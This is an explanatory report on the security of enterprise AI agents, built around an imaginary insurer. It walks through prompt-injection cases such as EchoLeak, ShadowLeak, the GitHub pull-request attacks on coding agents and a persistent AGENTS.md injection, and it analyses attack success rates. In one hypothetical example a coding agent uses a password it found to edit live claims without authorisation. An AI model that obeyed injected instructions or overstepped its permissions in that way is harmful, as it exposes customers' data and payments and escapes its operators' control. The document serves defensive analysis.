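# Security of AI agents in companies: data access, injected instructions and agents from several vendors

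## How AI agents are installed in a company and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its text to a person who decides what to do with it, an agent can search a mailbox, change a customer's record or edit a program before anyone has looked at its output. Companies now connect agents to their documents, code and business systems, often with help from engineers sent by the AI vendor. Security therefore depends on what an agent can read, what it can change and whose instructions it follows.

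Much of the security of AI agents depends on accounts, permissions and logs, as in older computer systems. The newer problem is that a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so a document that an agent opens during a task can also change what the agent does.

An imaginary insurer sells home and motor policies and runs three AI agents. A support-ticket agent from vendor A answers policyholders' emails and web forms. A customer-records agent from vendor B looks up and updates policies, claims and bank details. A coding agent maintains the insurer's own software, including the website where people track their claims. It runs on a model that the insurer tuned on its internal code.

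### One request, step by step

A policyholder fills in the web form. A burst pipe flooded her kitchen, she filed a claim three weeks ago, and the website still shows no decision.

The model behind the support agent takes in text and produces text. It relies only on what it learned in training and on its context, which is everything it reads before producing its next output. At the start, the context contains the insurer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the policyholder's message. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, assembles such a context. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. These roles guide the model but are not enforced the way file permissions are on an ordinary program.

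The model first outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here, the call requests the customer's earlier messages. The model cannot fetch anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which other software receives the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The software that accesses the ticket system is called a connector. It lets an agent read from or act on a business system such as email, a code repository or a customer database.

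The agent software then adds the tool's result to the existing text and runs the model again on all of it, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that one turn could include hundreds of calls. Codex replaces the text with a shorter version when it grows too long, but until then everything stays, so a sentence from an email that came in at the second step can still influence what the model does at the fortieth.

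Every call passes through other software, so the insurer can check it there before anything happens, but how well this works depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the model may search several times before any response reaches the customer's software. The Codex sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user adds through MCP, a widely used standard for connectors, have to enforce their own limits, so an agent described as sandboxed may still have tools that the sandbox doesn't cover.

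The insurer's support agent now needs the rules on water damage. It gets them by retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents and places the best matches in the model's context. Each document should have an access control list, which records the people or groups that may read or change it. Whoever built the agent's connection to the search decides whether the search applies that list to the agent's requests.

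The support agent has no access to claims, so an orchestrator passes the question to vendor B's records agent. An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a job among other agents and combines their results. The records agent has its own model, context and tools. It reports that the insurer approved the claim nine days ago and that the website is out of date. The support agent drafts a reply saying the claim was approved, and the orchestrator opens a repair job for the coding agent.

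The coding agent differs from the others in where its knowledge of the company sits. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, in this case the insurer's code. A retrieved passage is in the context for one task and then gone, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself, and whatever the model absorbed is there for everyone who uses it. (Whether tuning beats retrieval by enough to justify that is disputed.)

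One complaint about a kitchen has now involved three agents and at least two outside vendors. If the orchestrator copied the policyholder's message into the repair job, which would be natural, then text that someone outside the company typed into a web form is in the context of an agent that edits the insurer's code.

### The engineers who do the installing

Forward-deployed engineers increasingly build and run companies' AI systems. They work inside the customer's company but are employed by a vendor or consultancy. Palantir, the data-analysis company, created the role. TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer* dates it to the early to mid-2010s, while other accounts place it some years earlier. Unlike traditional consultants, these engineers write code and stay through the launch.

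Installation follows a fairly standard order. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Deployment Company in May, it said a typical engagement begins with a diagnosis of where AI could create the most value. The engineers and the customer's leadership then choose a few workflows, and the engineers build, test and launch systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a similar process using the example of a group of medical practices, where engineers sit down with clinicians and IT staff and build tools for documentation, medical coding and insurers' prior authorisations.

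At the imaginary insurer, the engineer might choose water-damage claims, because there are many of them and the rules are clear. The engineer next sets up connectors to the ticket system, the claims handbook and the customer records. For each connector, somebody must decide which account it logs in with and what that account may do. The engineer then tests the agent on old tickets, puts it into service and hands it over to the insurer's staff.

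The decision about accounts matters most for security, but a trial can succeed even if that decision is wrong. Practitioners told TechTarget that pilots tend to succeed because they have narrow uses, curated data and close oversight, and that companies face permissions, old systems and compliance rules when real use begins. For example, a support agent using an administrator's account could answer fifty hand-picked tickets well without the trial revealing that the same account can open every medical report in the archive.

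The handover to the customer is the least settled step of an installation. ITPro's *Forward deployed engineers are big tech's latest gambit to drive AI adoption* reports that Amazon Web Services told customers its programme should leave them self-sufficient when a deployment ends. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote of supporting customers "over the long term". Emma Rowand, an analyst at Activant Capital, told Barron's that the labs are grabbing land, "and the land is operational dependency". If Rowand is right, a customer should not assume that the outside engineers' access will end automatically.

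Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 800 of these engineers in mid-November 2026, most of them hired within the previous year, according to a Barron's analysis carried in Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. Neither company discloses a figure. Barron's estimated the number from LinkedIn profiles and the staff of firms that the two had recently acquired, and it is probably roughly right.

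OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved much of this work into separate firms. OpenAI owns a majority of its Deployment Company, which started with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators. The purchase of Tomoro, an AI consultancy, was to add about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A second purchase, which Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported in July, raised the planned total into the hundreds. Anthropic's counterpart, Ode, has $1.5 billion in funding. Hellman & Friedman (2026), an investment firm that co-founded Ode, introduced it in July as a standalone company for mid-size customers, built around the staff of Fractional AI, another AI consultancy. Ode has 100 engineers, according to MarketScale.

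These headcounts leave out most of the field. Microsoft has announced $2.5 billion and about 6,000 experts for the same kind of work, and Amazon Web Services has announced $1 billion. With the OpenAI and Anthropic ventures included, the four technology providers' commitments between May and mid-July 2026 total roughly $9 billion, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*.

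TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* gives counts of US job advertisements for the role from Lightcast, a labour-market data firm: about 200 in 2023, a similar number in 2024, around 1,200 in 2025 and 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026. Fortune (2026), also using Lightcast data, reported growth of more than 1,000% from January–August 2025 to the same months of 2026. TechRadar's sixfold rise compares nine months of 2026 with the whole of 2025, so the two figures are consistent if most of the 2025 advertisements appeared late in the year. Not every advertisement leads to a hire, and one job can generate several advertisements.

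Of the four companies that placed the most ads, three were consultancies (Deloitte, Accenture and KPMG) and the fourth was Google. The labs are also training other firms' staff. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 forward-deployed engineers by the end of 2027, and the first groups include people from Accenture, Bain, Deloitte and McKinsey. This matters for security because the person who connects the insurer's claims archive to vendor A's agent may well work for neither company.

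### A platform for many agents: OpenAI Frontier

An engineer can set up each agent separately, but a company with dozens of them soon wants one place to manage them all. OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier for this purpose on 5 February 2026, at first for a limited set of customers. State Farm, a large American insurer, was among the first to adopt it.

Frontier has three main layers. The first, which OpenAI calls business context, connects data warehouses, customer databases, ticketing tools and internal applications, so that every agent uses the same information about the company. The execution layer lets agents work with files, run code and use tools, and stores memories of past tasks for later ones. The third layer, evaluation and optimisation, shows managers which agents are doing good work and feeds the results back. Security controls apply to all three layers. Each agent has its own identity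 with explicit permissions, much as an employee has an account. OpenAI says on its later product page that customers can limit that identity to what each task requires and audit the agent's actions in detailed logs.

This makes Frontier, among other things, a control plane, which is the software layer that registers agents, grants their permissions, checks their actions and keeps the logs. It also accepts agents that the customer built in-house or bought from other vendors, so our insurer could connect all three of its agents.

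OpenAI argues for the shared layer on the grounds that isolated agents fail for lack of context, and that each new one then adds complexity instead of helping. In one of its examples, from a manufacturer's hardware testing, agents that could combine simulation logs, internal documents and code cut the search for a fault's cause from about four hours to a few minutes. I see no reason to doubt that broad access helps with this kind of work, but isolation limits leaks, because an agent that can see only the ticket system can leak only tickets. A shared layer gives up some of that protection and relies on identities and permissions to restore it. Frontier lets companies set narrow permissions, but somebody still has to set them for each agent, which is the same tedious job that a hurried engineer is tempted to skip. Evaluation may not reveal the omission, since an agent can answer tickets very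 well with far more access than it needs.

A company is also unlikely to run everything on one platform. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, pointed to rival products from Salesforce and Microsoft, whose agents run inside the software where a company already keeps its customer data and documents. Both vendors are counting on customers to prefer these agents to a general one that works across every system. A business that buys both kinds will, like the insurer, have agents from different vendors that must pass work to one another.

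### Four kinds of harm

Once everything at the insurer is connected, people tend to call anything that goes wrong a "leak" or a "hack", but those words cover failures with different causes and remedies.

**Exposure to the wrong colleague** happens when an agent shows an employee data that the employee isn't allowed to see. It needs no attacker, and the data stays inside the company. For example, a call-centre trainee at an insurer asks the AI support agent how the company handles injury claims. The answer includes a named policyholder's medical report, because the connector's account can read the whole archive. The access control list would have stopped the trainee from opening the file directly. This failure is easy to miss because the answer looks helpful and the log shows an authorised account reading a document it had permission to read.

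**Exfiltration** is the movement of data out of the company to someone not entitled to it. It can happen by mistake, as when two policyholders share a surname and the support agent sends one of them the other's claim history. An outsider can also cause it deliberately through prompt injection, by submitting a ticket containing text that the agent treats as an instruction to collect other customers' details and put them in its reply. Either way, the data needs a route out. Vendor B's records agent cannot write to anyone outside the insurer, so it is fairly safe on its own, but it passes what it finds to vendor A's support agent, whose job is to write to outsiders. Reviewers who assess each agent separately could approve both and miss the route they form together.

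**A hijacked action** also starts with a successful injection, but the attacker wants to change something in the insurer's systems and may have no interest in its data. Hijacking means the agent uses the permissions it already has to pursue the attacker's aim. A message in the ticket leads the support agent to ask the records agent to change the bank details for the burst-pipe claim. The records agent makes the update, and the payment goes to a stranger. No confidential record has left the company, so a filter that scans outgoing mail for personal data would not detect the attack.

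**Overreach** can produce equally bad changes without an attacker. The coding agent is assigned to correct the out-of-date claim status on the website, but it cannot reproduce the fault on the test system. It finds a password for the live database in a configuration file and uses it to edit the records directly, and in doing so marks several undecided claims as approved. The agent was working toward the insurer's goal, but nobody had authorised its method. This might look just like a hijacking in the logs, so an investigator would have to check the agent's context for planted instructions.

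Even a perfect detector of injected text would therefore not have prevented the incident involving the trainee's medical report or the coding agent's database edits. Least privilege, the practice of giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs, would have kept the medical report from the support agent and the live password from the coding agent. But if the records agent's job includes changing bank details, an attacker who hijacks a request can still misuse that permission.

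Better models help with some of this, but the model is only one of four layers. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness (the software that runs the model's loop), a tool that permits too much, or an exposed environment. The insurer has all three weaknesses, and a much better model from Vendor A would not remove them. Its orchestrator copies a stranger's words into a coding job, its update tool accepts any bank account, and one of its configuration files contains a live password.

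## How injected text takes control of an agent

Prompt injection is text that an agent treats as an instruction even though its author has no authority over that agent. A request to change a policyholder's bank details is an ordinary instruction if an employee of the insurer sends it to the records agent, but it is an injection if it arrives in a stranger's email and the agent acts on it. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. An attacker can do this without an account on the company's systems, as long as they can put text where the agent will read it.

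Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. In indirect injection the user is usually the victim, and the injected request may not break any of those rules. Agents routinely forward files and update addresses, so a model that refuses every harmful question may still forward a file to the wrong person. One attack can use both techniques. Microsoft (2026) analysed a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and listed prompt injection as the way to steer the agent and jailbreaking as the way to overcome the model's tendency to refuse to reveal a secret key.

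An agent can also do damage through its own error, as the insurer's coding agent did when it found a live password and edited the claims database. To tell such an error from a hijacking, an investigator could remove the outsider's text from the context and rerun the task several times, because a model's output varies. If the agent still edits the database, the text probably wasn't the cause.

### Where the name comes from, and why it misleads

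The programmer Simon Willison used the name "prompt injection" in a September 2022 post about GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Developers were building applications by pasting a user's text beneath a fixed instruction, and users found that their text could override the instruction. Preamble, a security company, described the same weakness in GPT-3. In these first cases, the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead plant text in material that the application would later retrieve, and so reach other people's sessions remotely. They demonstrated this on their own test applications and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

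Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is now nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL into the surname box can make the database run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database then never runs the surname as a command, whatever it contains.

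The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an objection to the comparison in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, argues that a language model has no equivalent of the blank in the query. In its example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The model receives that instruction in the same way as the recruiter's request, and predicts the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of the text together. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

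David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older software, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a user with low privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but on this view a model stays confusable, so the company has to limit the damage by design. Security staff who compare prompt injection with SQL injection may put off that design work while they wait for an equivalent of the parameterised query.

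### EchoLeak: from an email to an outgoing request

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. Microsoft finished the fix in May and the researchers published their report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw, EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

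The attacker first emails an employee, from any address. Microsoft had a classifier, a program trained to recognise injections, that was supposed to keep such emails from reaching the model. The researchers' email read like guidance for the employee, and the classifier let it through. Injections worded this way are hard for any filter to catch because ordinary office email is full of instructions to its readers.

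The attack continues only when the employee asks Copilot a question. If the question matches part of the attacker's email, retrieval puts that part in the model's context next to the company's own documents. The researchers made a match more likely by writing a long email that covered several common office subjects. Reports called the attack "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email or follow a link.

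The email instructs the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the web address of an image. When a browser displays the model's answer, it automatically requests the image from that address, and whoever runs the server can read the address, including any data in it.

Two more defences should have prevented this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web content on a user's behalf, and it passed the request on to the attacker's server. *EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral, treats this chaining of several bypasses as the core of the attack. Each component did something it was allowed to do: Copilot read mail, the browser contacted an approved site, and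 the Teams service fetched an address.

The attack could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved, but not everything the employee could open. Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source cause the model to use trusted data that the source has no right to. The insurer's support agent would have the same fault if a policyholder's message could make it quote from another policyholder's file.

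Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Ravia calls EchoLeak a breakthrough and says customers' administrators had no setting that would have stopped it. Aim sells guardrails against this class of attack, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Willison's description fits the mechanism better than Ravia's, though EchoLeak added proof that the combination worked in a widely used office product with several defences switched on.

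ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, was harder for a company to notice. A crafted email led the agent to search a Gmail inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that included the data. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have seen it.

### Pull requests that steered coding agents

Outsiders can reach an agent even more directly through code repositories. On GitHub, the largest host of program code, anyone with an account can usually propose a change to a public project (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue). Many projects use GitHub Actions, a service that automatically starts a program when someone does either. The program runs on a temporary machine that often holds access tokens and API keys, which are passwords for software. Companies have begun to run AI agents this way to review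 proposed changes or sort reports.

In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan reported to Anthropic that a pull request's title could take over Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding vulnerabilities in proposed code changes. When Guan put a command in the title, the agent ran it and posted the output as a security finding, where Guan could read it. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could.

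Guan then tried two more agents with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own API key in a comment after the team added text that posed as a trusted section of the agent's instructions. GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three defences outside the model: it withheld credentials from the commands the agent ran, scanned output for secrets and restricted network connections. The team hid its text in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display, and the attack needed a developer, who saw only a normal report, to assign the issue to the agent. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the credentials were still present elsewhere on the machine and were sent out in an ordinary code upload, which the network restrictions allowed.

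An attacker who plants text in a web page has to wait for someone to ask an agent about that page. In the Anthropic and Google cases, the attacker started the agent by opening the pull request or filing the issue. The attacker also didn't need their own server to receive the stolen keys, because the keys came back through GitHub.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid bounties of $100 (Anthropic), $1,337 (Google) and $500 (GitHub), according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic had rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. But none published a security advisory or requested a CVE number, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Companies' vulnerability scanners rely on those records. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can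 steal creds*, that some users had set their systems to stay on a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable".

The vendors did not answer Lyons's questions, so their position has to be inferred from their actions. GitHub classed the finding as a known architectural limitation. Anthropic added a warning to the documentation of *claude-code-security-review* that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It also recommended a setting that requires a maintainer's approval for outside contributors. This response is understandable, because an advisory normally tells users which version fixes a fault, and no version fixes this one. Google added text to the agent's instructions but left the same tools available. Anthropic blocked one command, but Guan believed the attack would still work in principle with different wording,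 though he had not attempted a full bypass.

That reasoning doesn't justify silence, because an advisory can also tell users to change their settings. Google published one nine days after Lyons's report, for separate flaws in Gemini CLI that other researchers had found. The entry in OSV, a public vulnerability database, lists the maximum severity of 10.0 (*GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026). In one mode the program had ignored the operator's list of permitted commands, so an injection could run any command. Google fixed this and told users to review their configuration. Anthropic published an advisory in June for a website that Claude Code could contact without asking permission and that an attacker could use to receive data (OSV, *CVE-2026-54316*, 2026). Both vendors evidently could publish advisories when they saw a definite fault in the software around the model. The problems Guan found left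 users just as exposed, and a warning in the documentation reaches only the people who reread it.

Outsiders are already trying such attacks. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team saw injection attempts in public repositories that used AI agents from several vendors. In one attempt, a request for a harmless-sounding feature led an agent to propose a change that would have stolen the login sessions of visitors to a documentation site. The target was a copy of a real project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was testing what worked before using it elsewhere.

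### Injection that stays in memory

An injected sentence normally disappears with the context when the task ends. But developers often let agents save notes or files that the software loads into later contexts. An injection that gets into such a file can steer tasks unrelated to the email or issue it came from.

Researchers at Novee Security demonstrated an attack on OpenAI's own repository for Codex in which injected text carried over from one run of the agent to the next. Codex looks for a file named AGENTS.md, where a project's developers leave standing instructions. The repository used Codex in several passes to find duplicate issue reports, and the passes shared a working folder. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that text in an issue could lead one run to write the attacker's instructions into AGENTS.md. The next run would then treat them as the developers' instructions,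 even if it never saw the original issue.

OpenAI separated the stages and now documents the file as untrusted input. Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, though that doesn't prove an attack would succeed there.

The demonstration covered a file that passed between stages of one automated job. A memory that an agent keeps for months would give the same text more opportunities and make the cause harder to trace. Suppose the insurer's support agent saves a note after each conversation, and one note records that a certain repair firm no longer needs its invoices checked. A policyholder wrote that sentence. Deleting the policyholder's email would leave the note in place, and an employee who finds it later has no easy way to know where it came from unless the software recorded the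 source. (EchoLeak had a weaker form of persistence: the email stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again.)

### Why a model alone cannot guarantee safety

These cases support a general argument, which David C makes in part and which has three premises:

1. A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text.
2. The model infers from that text whose instructions to follow, and nothing inside the model enforces the answer.
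3. Anyone who can write what the agent reads can therefore try to command it.

If all three hold, a better model can make hijacking rarer but cannot rule it out.

Developers usually respond to the single stream by marking the untrusted text. Software can wrap a retrieved email in tags, or change its appearance throughout, so that the model can see where it begins and ends. David C cites Microsoft research which found that marking makes injection harder. An attacker may imitate ordinary tags, as the Gemini attack did with its false trusted section, but a developer can prevent that by reserving certain markers and stripping them from all outside text. The model can then receive reliable information about where a passage came from, which makes the single stream less of a problem. But the model still has to act on that information, and labeling a passage untrusted doesn't stop it from influencing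 the output.

Developers address this by training models to follow the priority order of the roles, with retrieved documents at the bottom. This training does change behaviour, but it only instils a learned tendency, and how far it lowers the attack success rate has to be measured. A trained model still has to recognise an attack from its wording, which can vary without limit, whereas a database handles any surname safely because its protection doesn't depend on what the surname says. Ravia makes this point about the classifiers that missed the EchoLeak email, saying that injections can hide behind so many topics, tones and languages that good training data is scarce.

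Another difficulty, which no labelling would remove, is that the same text can be both data and a legitimate request. A policyholder who writes "please pay the claim into my new account" has supplied data and made a request that the insurer may want its agent to carry out. An agent that ignored every request in a ticket would be useless for customer support. The insurer needs to know whether this person may ask for this change to this policy, and a check against the customer database can settle that far more reliably than a model reading the email. An agent that only summarises documents never needs to obey them, so marking and training should protect it better.

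Only people whose text reaches an agent can try to give it commands. Anthropic advises holding outside pull requests for approval, which reduces the number of people who can. But an insurer can't ask policyholders to stop writing, and some agents have the job of checking potentially hostile material, so nobody can vet it before they read it. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a demonstration in which instructions scattered through a software library's source code took over Claude Code and Codex while the agents were checking that library for security problems. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were recent in mid-2026.

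Employees can't guarantee safety either. They fall for phishing emails, and Guan describes prompt injection as phishing for machines. But companies don't rely on employees' judgement alone. They set payment limits and require second signatures. Attackers can also rehearse against a model more easily than against a person. They can use the configuration in a public repository to copy the agent's whole setup, then try different texts until one works, as Microsoft suspects happened with the documentation site.

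Elad Meged, who led the Novee research, says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the surrounding software decided what to trust. For instance, the software approves a command because it only reads a file, and a later step publishes the agent's output by default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they publish a secret. This is compatible with the view of David C, who also looks to ordinary software for the firm limits, but it shows how hard those limits are to build. Anthropic closed each hole that Meged reported, and after every fix Meged's team found another way to get the secrets out. Meged proposes checking trust again at the point where the software uses a result, instead of relying on an approval that an earlier step gave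 for a different purpose.

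## How often injection succeeds

Researchers usually measure the risk of hijacking by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their aim. Some testers count scenarios instead, and record a success for the attacker if any of, say, fifteen attempts at a scenario works. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has scored 0.5% by the first measure and 63% by the second, so a rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

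The success rate also depends on the attacker's skill, whether safeguards outside the model are switched on, and the kind of environment the agent works in, such as program code, a web browser, a desktop or business connectors.

### The newest rates

Gray Swan, which builds attack tools and tests for AI models, launched a public record of safety results in December 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run each new model on them and keep the test items private so they stay out of training data.

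iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest rates for prompt injection. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable at 94.3%, although Nvidia had helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot.

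Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An insurer might choose one to keep its data on its own servers rather than send it to an AI vendor, but on these figures its agent would be much easier for an outsider to hijack.

OpenAI and Anthropic had published results from related Gray Swan tests earlier in the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, gives an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, on a set of 1,810 attacks. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%. Anthropic's July report on Claude Opus 5 used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.2% for single attempts and 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

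| Results published | Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| December 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
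| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Space Lab |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | The Space Lab |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Space Lab |
| July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | The Space Lab |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | The Space Lab |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, at 20.0% and 27.0%, although the same company tested it both times with the same number of attempts. The most likely reason is that OpenAI's set included other attacks, though OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times safer. Comparing each model with Sol on the same set of attacks is fairer. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's (2.0% against 20.0%), and Astra's was just under a third (8.5% against 27.0%).

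Small differences near the top of the table probably mean nothing. If Gray Swan ran each of the 1,130 attacks once against Opus 5, a rate of 0.2% would be two or three successes, which is too few to tell Opus 5 and Mythos 5 apart.

### 272,000 attempts by the public

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking.

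The organisers built 41 scenarios: 18 with business and household tools, 15 with program code and 8 in which the agent operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. In each, the agent was already working on an ordinary task. In one scenario, a user had asked the agent to look for urgent emails. The participant controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox and tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

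In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the first condition and a language model judged the second. The published rates are therefore lower than the rates of hijacking alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of cases but gave no sign of it in only about half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, and its final answer revealed the attack about three times out of four. If nobody at the insurer reads the agent's final answers, the rates of hijacking alone are the relevant ones.

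Even a 0.5% success rate leaves a model vulnerable to repeated attempts. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and broke 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they broke all 37. For every model, successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace as attempts continued, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

One attack template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When replayed on other models, attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop the attack against a strong one.

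A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to injection. Across 13 models, the correlation between score on a hard science test and attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues attribute more of the difference to how each developer trains its models. The December results fit that explanation, because Google went from the worst score in the competition to the best on the tracker.

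An earlier challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute had a similar overall success rate of 3.4%, or 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). The later competition used newer models and different goals, and also required concealment, so the similar rates don't show whether models became more resistant over the year.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

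Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the attempts before it. An attacker then fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For Opus 5, *p* is 0.2% and *k* is 15, which gives about 3.0%. The measured figure was 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even 0.15%, the smallest value that rounds up to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

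The attempts are probably not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If attackers had a 5.6% chance per attempt in one of the 28 scenarios and no chance in the other 27, the average over all scenarios would be 0.2% for one attempt and about 2.1% for fifteen, very close to the published figures. A very low average can therefore hide a weak scenario, although other mixtures would fit as well, so this is not evidence that Opus 5 has exactly one. If the insurer's ticket system resembled the weak scenario in this example, an attacker with fifty attempts would succeed about 94% of the time.

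Older models show the same pattern more strongly:

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, mixed surfaces | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, mixed attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, mixed attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

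The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat.

A setup that has survived a hundred varied attempts is probably one of the harder ones to attack, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average rate implies. However, tests weight every scenario equally, whereas an attacker can choose where to attack and will keep returning to a weak scenario after finding it.

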